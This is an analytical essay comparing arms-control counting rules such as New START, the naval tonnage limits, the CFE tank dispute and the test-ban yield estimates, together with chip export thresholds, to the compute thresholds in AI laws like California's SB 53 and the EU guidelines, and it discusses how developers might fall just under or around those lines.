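New START, signed in April 2010, replaced attribution for missiles with an actual count. Under the treaty text published by NTI, a nuclear security organisation, each deployed missile counts as the number of reentry vehicles on it. A reentry vehicle is the casing that protects one warhead as it reenters the atmosphere. START I did not count reentry vehicles directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

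The United States wanted the change because its navy put different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type, so any single attributed number would have been too high for many of them. The change required more missile inspections, which both governments accepted.

Neither the United States nor Russia keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime, so an actual count would have been zero. The United States proposed counting the weapons at bomber bases instead, but Russia refused. The negotiators settled on counting one weapon per bomber, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010).

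Kristensen (2010), an analyst of nuclear forces, called this rule of one warhead per bomber a "fake" count. He estimated that it would leave out about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads in the forces of the time. A Russian base with 36 bombers would count as 36 warheads even if its bunkers held hundreds. He also asked why the negotiators hadn't chosen ten per bomber, which wouldn't have required inspecting bunkers either. Perhaps it was because, under the same overall limit, a higher number would have pushed the United States to move more warheads from its submarine missiles into reserve.

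Each side got something it wanted. Russia kept inspectors out of its bunkers, and the United States could fill the spare room under the 1,550-warhead limit with missile warheads. Brookings estimated that either country could have 1,800 to 2,000 warheads and still comply. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* objected that the treaty had also dropped START I's cap of 16 to 20 cruise missiles per bomber. Adding weapons to an existing bomber no longer raised the count.

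The rule could also overcount. The first American figures under the treaty included about 144 bombers, but fewer than half had a nuclear mission, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*. The rest still had some of the equipment that made them countable.

Suppose the United States has 20 bombers that can each carry 20 cruise missiles, and 20 Minuteman III missiles that each have one warhead instead of the usual three. The three treaties count them as follows, assuming that the bombers are among the first 150 under START I and that the United States has not formally reduced the number of warheads attributed to each missile.

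| Rule | 20 bombers | 20 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 20 toward the launcher and bomber limit | 20 launchers with MIRVs |
| START I | 200 warheads | 60 warheads |
| New START | 20 warheads | 20 warheads |
| Full load | 400 weapons | 60 warheads |

New START's count matches the number of warheads on the missiles but far understates what the bombers can carry. START I's count includes 40 warheads that aren't on the missiles. But those 40 could be put back, and in that sense START I's count better reflects what the country could have in a year.

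This mattered because New START gave full credit for every warhead removed from a missile. The United States planned to reach its limit mainly by removing warheads and storing many of them. Pifer estimated that the United States could return to more than 3,000 warheads within months if Russia cheated. Russia had little room to add warheads because, as Kristensen noted, its missiles were already nearly full.

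Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States included weapons stored at bomber bases in its total. This rule led it to move large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage over the following years, which took them out of the count.

The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal extension or a successor. President Trump called for a new treaty. Since the expiry, no treaty has required either country to keep its stored warheads in storage.

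### Adding up the training

AI laws count actual computation, so they resemble New START's rule for missiles more than START I's attributed numbers. Deciding which computation to count is difficult. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it on smaller, selected sets of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. These later stages used to add little computation, but they can now account for a large share of the total.

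California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for everything after it:

7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

Neither stage reaches the 10^26 threshold alone, but together they cross it. If the threshold applied to each run separately, this developer would have no duties and could keep adding runs of 4 × 10^25 indefinitely.

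The law leaves some room for argument about reinforcement learning, because part of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts. If the model learns from every token it generates, generation makes up about a quarter of the computation, or two of the eight operations per parameter for each token.

Without that quarter, the later training in the example falls to 3 × 10^25 and the total is exactly 10^26. The law applies only above that figure, so it would not cover the developer. The natural reading of "computing for reinforcement learning" includes generation, but SB 53 is not explicit on this point. Generation's share can also be much larger than a quarter, since developers often discard many of the attempts they generate.

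The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. They exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data that is publicly available. All later training by the original provider adds to the same model's total, even after release. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that the model will cross it.

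Unlike a warhead count, a model's training compute never goes down. If a navy takes four warheads off a missile, the count under New START falls by four. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens raises the model's total, since that training also takes computation. Deleting half of the model's parameters wouldn't change the total. A developer who makes a model safer therefore gets no relief from a compute threshold, except in Europe, where it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

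### When a second company continues the training

Suppose two companies divide the work in the example. Company A uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train the model and publishes it for anyone to download. Company B downloads it and adds 4 × 10^25 operations.

The result appears to be a frontier model under SB 53, because the definition counts the computing power used in the original training run. It is less clear that anyone counts as its frontier developer. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the definition. Lawyers can read this in two ways, and both have awkward consequences.

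On a narrow reading, only a company's own computation counts. A used 7 × 10^25 operations and B used 4 × 10^25, so neither is a frontier developer, even though B's model is a frontier model. On a broad reading, A's computation also counts toward B's total, and B has a frontier developer's duties. But a two-person start-up that spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would also have those duties. It would have to publish a transparency report and report serious safety incidents to the state, although the heavier duties would apply only if it had $500 million in revenue.

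The words "has used" favour the narrow reading, which also spares small firms. But that reading makes counting the original run nearly pointless whenever someone else did that run. Two affiliated companies could even split the training between them to stay under the threshold, though a court might well disregard the arrangement.

The European guidelines deal with the problem directly. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than one third of the computation that trained the original. In the example:

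4 × 10^25 ÷ 7 × 10^25 ≈ 57 percent

B is therefore a provider, with its own duties. If B does not know how much computation A used, and A's model is one with systemic risk, the test instead uses a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The main attraction of this test is that it exempts hobbyists and most businesses. But because the test is a fraction, the amount of training it exempts grows with the computation used for the original model. Someone who starts from a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could add nearly 10^26 more, almost ten times the European threshold for a new model, without meeting the test.

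Companies can also build on one another's models. If three companies in turn each add 30 percent of the original training computation, the final model has used 1.9 times the original amount, though each company added less than a third of the original.

A more worrying gap involves modifications that use little computation. Fine-tuning a model of 500 billion parameters on ten million tokens takes about 3 × 10^19 operations, less than a three-millionth of 10^26. That can be enough to remove much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Such a modification might greatly increase the risk, which is the legal standard, while falling far below the one-third indicator. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative, so it could presumably disregard the number in such a case, but someone who strips the safeguards from an open model is unlikely to consult the Commission.

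### What distillation leaves out

Cumulative counting assumes that a model's abilities come from its own training. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) gets many of its abilities from a larger one (the teacher). Under the state laws, the student has its own count, which does not include the computation used to train the teacher.

New York's RAISE Act had a clause covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million, but the state dropped it in March 2026.

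The clause would have caught some important cases, but its edge was blurry. Take a teacher of 500 billion parameters that is itself a frontier model. It writes five trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a student of 100 billion parameters:

training the student: 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24 operations

writing the text: 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 5 × 10^24 operations

At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, training the student costs about $4.2 million and writing the text another $6.9 million. The student is below $5 million if only its own training counts, but reaches $11.1 million if the text counts too. Counting the text no longer changes the result under current state law, because the full 8 × 10^24 operations are only 8 percent of the threshold. The European guidelines would count the text if it isn't public, but the total would still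 be just below 10^25 operations.

The clause was open to reasonable objections. The law described distillation as training a smaller model to have similar or equivalent capabilities, so someone would have had to measure how similar the two models were. A developer that had trained on the outputs of a rival's chatbot might not know whether that chatbot was above the threshold. A lot of text on the internet now comes from AI models, so many developers train on it without setting out to copy anyone.

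The law could also borrow from START I's 40 percent rule and attribute a minimum amount of computation to any distilled model, say a tenth of its teacher's. If the teacher was trained with 2 × 10^27 operations, the student would start at 2 × 10^26 and be covered immediately.

But engineers could calculate the treaty's minimum from the weight of a warhead and the payload of a missile, and there is no comparable way to calculate how much ability a student model gets from its teacher. A tenth would be too much for a student that learned only to summarise emails, and perhaps too little for one that acquired most of its teacher's ability to break into computers. Dropping the clause made the three state laws simpler and more consistent, but it also exempted what may be the cheapest way to get a dangerous model.

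### Should every derivative count?

A rule by type would go further and cover every derivative of a covered model, much as SALT II counted every missile of a type that had once flown with MIRVs. California's vetoed SB 1047 came fairly close, requiring the developer of a covered model to guard against serious harm from its derivatives, including fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would instead have become the developer of a new covered model. Companies that publish their models objected that they cannot control what strangers do with them.

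The rule would be easier for a regulator to apply, because the regulator would need to know only where a model came from and would not have to add up its computation again after every change. The copy with its safeguards removed would be covered, however little computation it took to remove them. The rule suits a company that turns one large model into many versions for different customers, because it knows where each version came from and can change any of them.

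This presumption suits open models much less well. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, it applied to one government, which owned all 180 launchers and had accepted the overcount in a negotiation. A popular open model can have thousands of derivatives, most of them harmless, made by people who had no part in negotiating the rule. A student who fine-tunes a model to write better Welsh should not have to publish a safety report just because of the model they started from.

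Counting rules can also create an incentive that Lowenthal saw in 1982. If a treaty counts seven warheads for each missile, a country has little reason to load fewer. Similarly, if developers have the same duties for every derivative of a covered model, whatever it can do, a developer gains no legal advantage by removing knowledge of pathogens from the version it sells to schools. Other companies would have a reason to build on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, even if a covered model had better safeguards.

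SALT II allowed exceptions to its counting presumptions for differences that satellites could see, and an AI law could similarly exempt derivatives that are clearly less capable. But a missing ability is harder to verify in a model than in an aircraft. A photograph can show that an aircraft has no way to carry bombs, while a model has to be tested, and tests can miss dangerous abilities that a little more fine-tuning would bring back. The exemption would work best for obvious cases, such as a small model compressed to run a thermostat.

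On balance, a rule by type makes sense for a developer's own derivatives, with an exemption of this kind. Applying it in full to outsiders would be too broad, and a lighter duty makes more sense for them. Anyone who publishes a derivative could be required to name the parent model and state whether they changed its safeguards. The one-third test could still decide who takes on a provider's full duties.

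None of this would reliably catch distillation by an outsider. A fine-tuned copy usually has parameters close to its parent's, and an investigator with both files can compare them. But a distilled model can differ from its teacher in size and design and share none of its parameters, so its maker could leave the teacher's name off the form.

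## Building up to the line: treaty cruisers, relabelled tanks and export-grade chips

A developer that leaves its teacher model off a form has lied, and the remedy is fairly clear once somebody finds out. But many ways around a counting rule involve no lie. Under the imaginary treaty on guns wider than 150 millimetres, a country that builds a 149-millimetre gun is engaged in lawful optimization, because the gun is under the threshold. The country could also hand fifty heavy guns to its coastguard and say that the treaty covers only the army. This is relabelling, because only the guns' owner has changed. Or it could report a 155-millimetre gun as a 149-millimetre one, which is a false declaration. An inspector with a ruler would expose the false declaration, but would only confirm that the 149-millimetre gun is legal.

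### Ten thousand tons and eight inches

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a battleship race among the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed Britain to build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each (official text from the British foreign ministry, FCDO 1924). Cruisers were smaller, faster ships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade. The treaty did not limit their number, but each could be no more than 10,000 tons and carry no gun wider than 8 inches.

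A limit in tons needs a rule for weighing ships, because a ship's weight, or displacement, can change by thousands of tons as it burns fuel. The negotiators therefore defined a "standard displacement". In the National Library of New Zealand's copy of the treaty, this is the weight of a complete ship with its crew, ammunition, food and drinking water, but "without fuel or reserve feed-water on board". Feed water is the water a ship's boilers turn into steam.

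The history site Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship ever went to sea without fuel, but the definition excluded it as a compromise. American warships had to cross the Pacific and needed more fuel than Italian ones, which mostly stayed in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour. With fuel excluded, according to Naval Gazing, an American ship would still have been weaker than an Italian one, but the fight would have been much more even. The remaining disadvantage was presumably that bigger fuel tanks need a bigger hull.

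The *Pensacola*, the first American cruiser designed under the treaty, weighed 9,100 tons by the standard measure and 11,512 tons fully loaded, so about a fifth of its loaded weight didn't count toward the limit.

Most cruisers in 1922 had 6-inch guns and were far smaller than the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. Within a few years, ships built to the limit had become normal. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* describes a competition in "treaty cruisers", ships of the full 10,000 tons with several 8-inch guns. It also says France and Japan used the lack of limits on cruisers and submarines to make up for having fewer battleships. The treaty allowed all of this. Navies could expect the next enemy cruiser to be as big as the rules permitted, and a 7,000-ton ship would probably lose to it.

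Building exactly to a limit is difficult, because designers have to predict a ship's weight years before anyone can measure it. The Americans were cautious, and the *Pensacola* came out 900 tons under the 10,000-ton limit. They could have used that weight to thicken its thin armour. Japan's Myōkō class, built under the same limit, came to about 11,600 tons. Some of the excess may have been honest error, but 16 percent is probably too much to be error alone.

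### The Mogami class

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 tried to end the competition by dividing cruisers into light ones, with guns of up to 6.1 inches (155 millimetres), and heavy ones, which could have 8-inch guns. According to Naval Gazing (2019), the treaty allowed 15 heavy cruisers for Britain, 18 for the United States and 12 for Japan. It limited light cruisers by total tonnage, with 100,450 tons for Japan, but a single light cruiser could still weigh up to 10,000 tons. The treaty kept the Washington rules for weighing surface ships (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

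Japan already had its 12 heavy cruisers, so its next ones had to be light. The four ships of the Mogami class, which entered service from 1935, each had fifteen guns of exactly 155 millimetres. But the designers had made the mountings large enough for 8-inch turrets, and from 1939 the navy replaced the fifteen guns with ten 8-inch ones. The weight of a shell grows roughly with the cube of its width, so the change in what a ship could fire at once was:

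(10 ÷ 15) × (8 ÷ 6.1)³ ≈ 1.5

Each ship could now fire about 50% more weight, and Japan had added four heavy cruisers to its original 12. The swap was legal because the naval limits had expired at the end of 1936, and the earlier guns had complied with them until then.

The tonnage was another matter. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons each, but they came to about 11,000:

declared: 4 × 8,500 = 34,000 tons

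actual: 4 × 11,000 = 44,000 tons

The missing 10,000 tons were a tenth of Japan's allowance for light cruisers. Each ship also exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for a single cruiser. Naval Gazing calls the class probably the worst violator of the tonnage limit. Some of the extra weight came from later work to strengthen the hulls and make the ships more stable, so Japan may not have planned all of it.

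The Mogami class therefore combined a lawful design with a false declaration of weight, and other navies had no good way to distinguish the two at the time. They could count the guns through binoculars but couldn't see how much the ship weighed, and the treaties gave them no right to board and check. They could respond only by building more ships of their own. The United States built the Brooklyn class, light cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons that also had fifteen guns, so the new limit had produced a new standard design.

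### Under 600 tons

Article 8 of the London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less (National Library of New Zealand), so a navy could build as many of them as it liked. Japan planned 20 torpedo boats under this exemption and tried to arm them like small destroyers.

One of them, the *Tomozuru*, displaced 535 tons and carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. Most of the weapons' weight sat high above the water. The navy took delivery of the boat on 24 February 1934. On 12 March it capsized in a storm, and most of its crew of 113 died.

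The disaster forced the Japanese navy to review the stability of its other recent designs. It rebuilt the *Tomozuru* and its three sister ships with lighter guns and half as many torpedo tubes. The rebuilt ships weighed 600 tons and were two knots slower. The navy cancelled the other 16 ships planned for the class. Its next class of torpedo boats displaced 840 tons, well above the limit for the exemption.

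As far as anyone knows, the *Tomozuru* was within the rules. The limit made it dangerous by giving designers a reason to leave out weight that kept the boat upright but didn't help it fight. AI developers could face a mild version of the same incentive, because safety training counts toward the compute total and a developer aiming for 9.9 × 10^25 operations might cut it first. The comparison is loose. Safety training usually takes a small share of a run, so cutting it would free up little compute, and doing so would put the public at risk, whereas the *Tomozuru* endangered the navy's own crew.

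### Tanks that joined the navy

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery, among other weapons, between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Twenty-two states signed it on 19 November 1990 and exchanged data on their forces the same day. The Soviet Union left out 6,289 items that it had assigned to naval infantry, coastal defence and other organisations outside the army, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. The items included the equipment of three whole army divisions.

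Soviet generals argued that the treaty's counting rules didn't apply to these organisations. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, said that the naval equipment might belong in some future treaty on navies. A US government commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, says that the other 21 states found no basis for this in the text or in the record of the negotiations. In February 1991 the Soviet Union corrected some of its figures, but it still left out almost 5,500 items:

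| Force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic rocket forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,426 | 1,080 |

A tank is just as capable with a naval crew. If the other states had accepted the argument that tanks assigned to naval units were exempt from the limits, any of them could have lowered its count by signing a transfer order.

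James Woolsey, who negotiated for the United States, told Yazov this would happen "over my dead body", according to a history from the Federation of American Scientists. President Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate. When the Soviet foreign minister asked for flexibility in March, Secretary of State James Baker replied, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." The British government also rejected the Soviet claim, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament.

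The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) settled the dispute in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The naval and coastal units kept their equipment, but the Soviet Union had to hold that much less elsewhere. Its limit for tanks was 13,150, so with 933 in naval and coastal units it could have 12,217 in the rest of its forces. It also promised extra cuts equal to everything those units had held when it signed the treaty. The rocket forces' 1,701 vehicles were not counted, but their number was capped. The statement made it a general rule that all other land-based equipment in the treaty's categories would count "irrespective of assignment".

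Neither side had to admit that it had misread the treaty. The statement was legally binding but stood outside the treaty, and its drafters invented the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty covered the equipment. Half of the 933 tanks, or 466.5, had to be eliminated within Europe. The Soviet delegation agreed that destroying half a tank would be absurd, and the two sides settled on 467.

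The Soviet Union could meet part of the extra cut by changing the category of 753 armoured carriers. If it removed the seats from one side of each vehicle and welded in ammunition racks, the treaty would no longer limit them. Unlike the transfer to the navy, this changed the vehicles physically, so each could carry fewer soldiers.

Before signing the treaty in 1990, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty wouldn't count them. The British government told Parliament that the stockpile was worrying but not illegal. The other states got only a separate promise to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces by the end of 1995, and Russia missed that deadline. American officials also suspected that the Soviet data left out 20,000 to 40,000 pieces. In January 1991 new intelligence estimates reduced the gap to 2,000 or 3,000, and the accusation of false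 reporting faded.

The relabelled equipment was only about an eighth of what the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals, yet it delayed the treaty for seven months. The other governments probably cared most about the precedent.

### Chips for the Chinese market

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly to slow its development of AI for military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to apply for licences, which the bureau would normally refuse. The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. The second was an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*,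 2022). The interconnect carries data between chips, which matters for training because thousands of chips have to share their results.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by cutting the interconnect. Its A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market, with the same processing score. The scores below follow from Nvidia's published speeds:

| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
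|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H800 scored more than three times the processing limit but was still legal because the rule joined its two tests with "and". Article 15 of the 1930 London treaty, also from the National Library of New Zealand, used "or". It counted a surface warship other than a battleship or carrier as a cruiser if it exceeded 1,850 tons or had a gun wider than 5.1 inches, so a navy had to keep a ship within both limits to avoid that category.

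Nobody could punish Nvidia for selling a legal chip, so the bureau had to write a new rule, which took a year. In the meantime, Chinese companies bought the chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test. It kept the processing score, now under the name total processing performance, and added a measure of how much performance a chip packs into its area:

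performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

According to Export Compliance Daily, the strictest tier covered chips with a score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The bureau explained that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training.

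The density rule makes it harder to avoid the licence requirement by dividing a big chip into small ones. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If Nvidia divided it into nine equal chips, each would score about 1,760, far below 4,800, but the density would still be 19 and all nine would need licences. Ten equal chips would score 1,580 each and need no licence, but Nvidia would then have to join them together, losing some speed.

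Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted the new rule closely. Its score of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density is about 2.9, just below 3.2. The rule didn't limit memory speed, and there the H20 was faster than the H100. Memory speed matters a lot when a chip runs a model, because it has to read the whole model from memory for each token it writes. With a 70-gigabyte model and a single user, the upper limits are:

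H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's performance by the rule's measure, yet it was better at this job. Its advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can then read the model once and process all their requests together.

The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The April order also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed, so it restricted the property that the earlier rule had left out.

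### A limit that nobody can design for

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its much more powerful H200 to China for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

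This time the bureau set the limit to fit existing chips. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X scores about 20,900. More importantly, the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, so a company can't design a new chip to score 20,999 and use the easier procedure. If a chip's specifications have changed since its launch, the exporter has to explain why.

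The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of the chips before they leave the country, to guard against false declarations. Unlike the earlier chip rules, it limits quantity. A company's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.

These provisions improve the drafting, whatever one thinks of selling the H200, but they don't guarantee strict enforcement or even much trade. In January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that White House adviser David Sacks had said China was rejecting the chip. Later, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

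The disputes of 2026 have been more about which companies count as Chinese than about the chips. On 31 May the bureau confirmed that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought advanced chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. The bureau's answer resembles the one in Vienna, where the count stopped depending on which service owned a tank.

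A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence for chips they know will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips would take just over a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

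The rule adds together data centers that share work over a network. The bureau's 2022 definition of a supercomputer covered only machines that fit within 41,600 cubic feet, so an owner could in theory have escaped it by spreading the machine over a larger hall. The new test has no volume limit. Sites that cooperate on one training run would presumably count as linked, but copies of a finished model can run separately. A company could perhaps rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected centers and run thousands of agents without reaching the threshold at any of them.

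On the day the rule took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

Other cases involve suspected cheating. Lawmakers are examining how officials handled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A better performance formula would do nothing about smuggling, because laboratory tests can confirm what a chip is but not where it goes afterwards.

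### Which remedies carry over to models

An AI law can't copy the best provision of the January rule, because that provision admits only existing products and a training threshold has to cover models that nobody has built yet. The demand for an explanation would carry over more easily. A developer whose model ended up slightly below the threshold could be required to state when and why it set the size of the training run. A company could invent a reason, but it would then be making a false statement about a choice that was itself lawful.

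A developer could easily relabel part of a training run, by presenting the last stage as a separate model or recording some reinforcement learning as "evaluation". The Vienna remedy would be to count all the computation that helped to change a model's parameters, whatever the developer calls it. This is a good principle, but it is harder to apply to training than to tanks. Anyone can recognise a tank by sight, even in a naval barracks. To tell an evaluation from training, a regulator would have to find out whether the developer later used the results to improve the model.

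False declarations are even harder to catch. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and a navy could in principle have weighed a cruiser, but no property of a finished model reveals how many operations went into training it. The usual estimate combines the model's size with the number of training tokens, and the token count has to come from the developer's records.

### Have developers trained to just below a threshold?

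Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a developer stopped or split a training run to stay below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because developers often keep their totals secret and outsiders' estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations might appear in a database as anything from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26. Economists can detect tax avoidance when an unusual number of people have incomes just below a tax bracket, but they need accurate income data.

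A low training-compute total usually has an ordinary explanation. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The company had a limited supply of chips, and nothing suggests that it chose the figure with European law in mind.

There are also good reasons to expect less crowding below the line than with cruisers or chips. The naval treaties banned cruisers above 10,000 tons, and a chip above the 2023 limits had almost no chance of an export licence for China. An AI developer that crosses 10^26 operations may carry on but has to publish some documents. Going from 9.9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 would cost about $29 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company willing to pay that for a better model will probably not forgo the improvement to avoid a transparency report. The leading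 developers also want models far above the threshold, so they would lose much more by stopping below it than by complying with the duties.

The incentive to stay under the line is stronger for a smaller company whose planned model falls near it, since the company would lose very little by stopping short. It would be stronger for everyone if crossing the line had worse consequences, such as the suspensions the FRONTIER Act would allow. Europe may be the best place to look for this behavior now, because its threshold is ten times lower and its heavier duties start there.

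Regulators could prepare by collecting exact figures before the incentive to stay under the threshold grows. A law could require developers to report any training total above half the threshold, with no other duty attached. This would create another line at 5 × 10^25 operations, but few companies would redesign a model just to avoid reporting.

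## Lines on a property that has to be measured: missile range, explosive yield and dangerous capability

A developer can look up how much compute it used to train a model, but it has to estimate how much the model would help someone make a pathogen. Explosive yield and missile range also have to be estimated, even by the country that owns the weapon. One treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set limits on explosive yield and another set limits on missile range, and the United States spent years accusing Moscow of violating each of them. The accusations about yield were probably wrong, but those about a missile's range were probably right.

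### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT), roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The difficulty of measuring yields had little influence on the choice of a 150-kiloton limit, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest constrained American weapons designers least. The designers also had until April 1976,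 when the limit took effect, to test warheads with two to seven times the permitted yield.

A 1976 companion treaty put the same limit on single nuclear explosions for industrial purposes such as excavation. Without it, either government could have relabelled a large weapons test as civil engineering.

### Reading a yield from a tremor

An underground explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake, and stations thousands of kilometres away can record it. Analysts mostly used the P wave, which usually arrives first. They took the largest swing in the first few seconds of the recording, divided it by the length of one cycle, took the logarithm and corrected for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's magnitude. A second formula relates magnitude to yield:

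magnitude = a + b × log yield

The constants a and b are estimated from explosions of known yield. American analysts had data from their own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P wave. The ground beneath Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, is cooler and lets more of the wave through, so the same explosion produces a larger magnitude there.

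The United States kept its own constants secret. Two sets that seismologists have published appear in Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log yield

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log yield

Suppose the Soviet Union tested a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude would be:

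4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 ≈ 6.08

An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get:

(6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.67, and 10^2.67 ≈ 470 kilotons

A seismic magnitude of 5.68 means about 150 kilotons in Nevada but only 44 at Semipalatinsk. A legal test at Semipalatinsk would therefore appear to be three times the limit if its yield were estimated using the Nevada relation. Small errors matter too, because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. At Semipalatinsk, adding 0.1 to the magnitude raises the estimated yield by 36 percent.

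American seismologists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### Ten years of accusations

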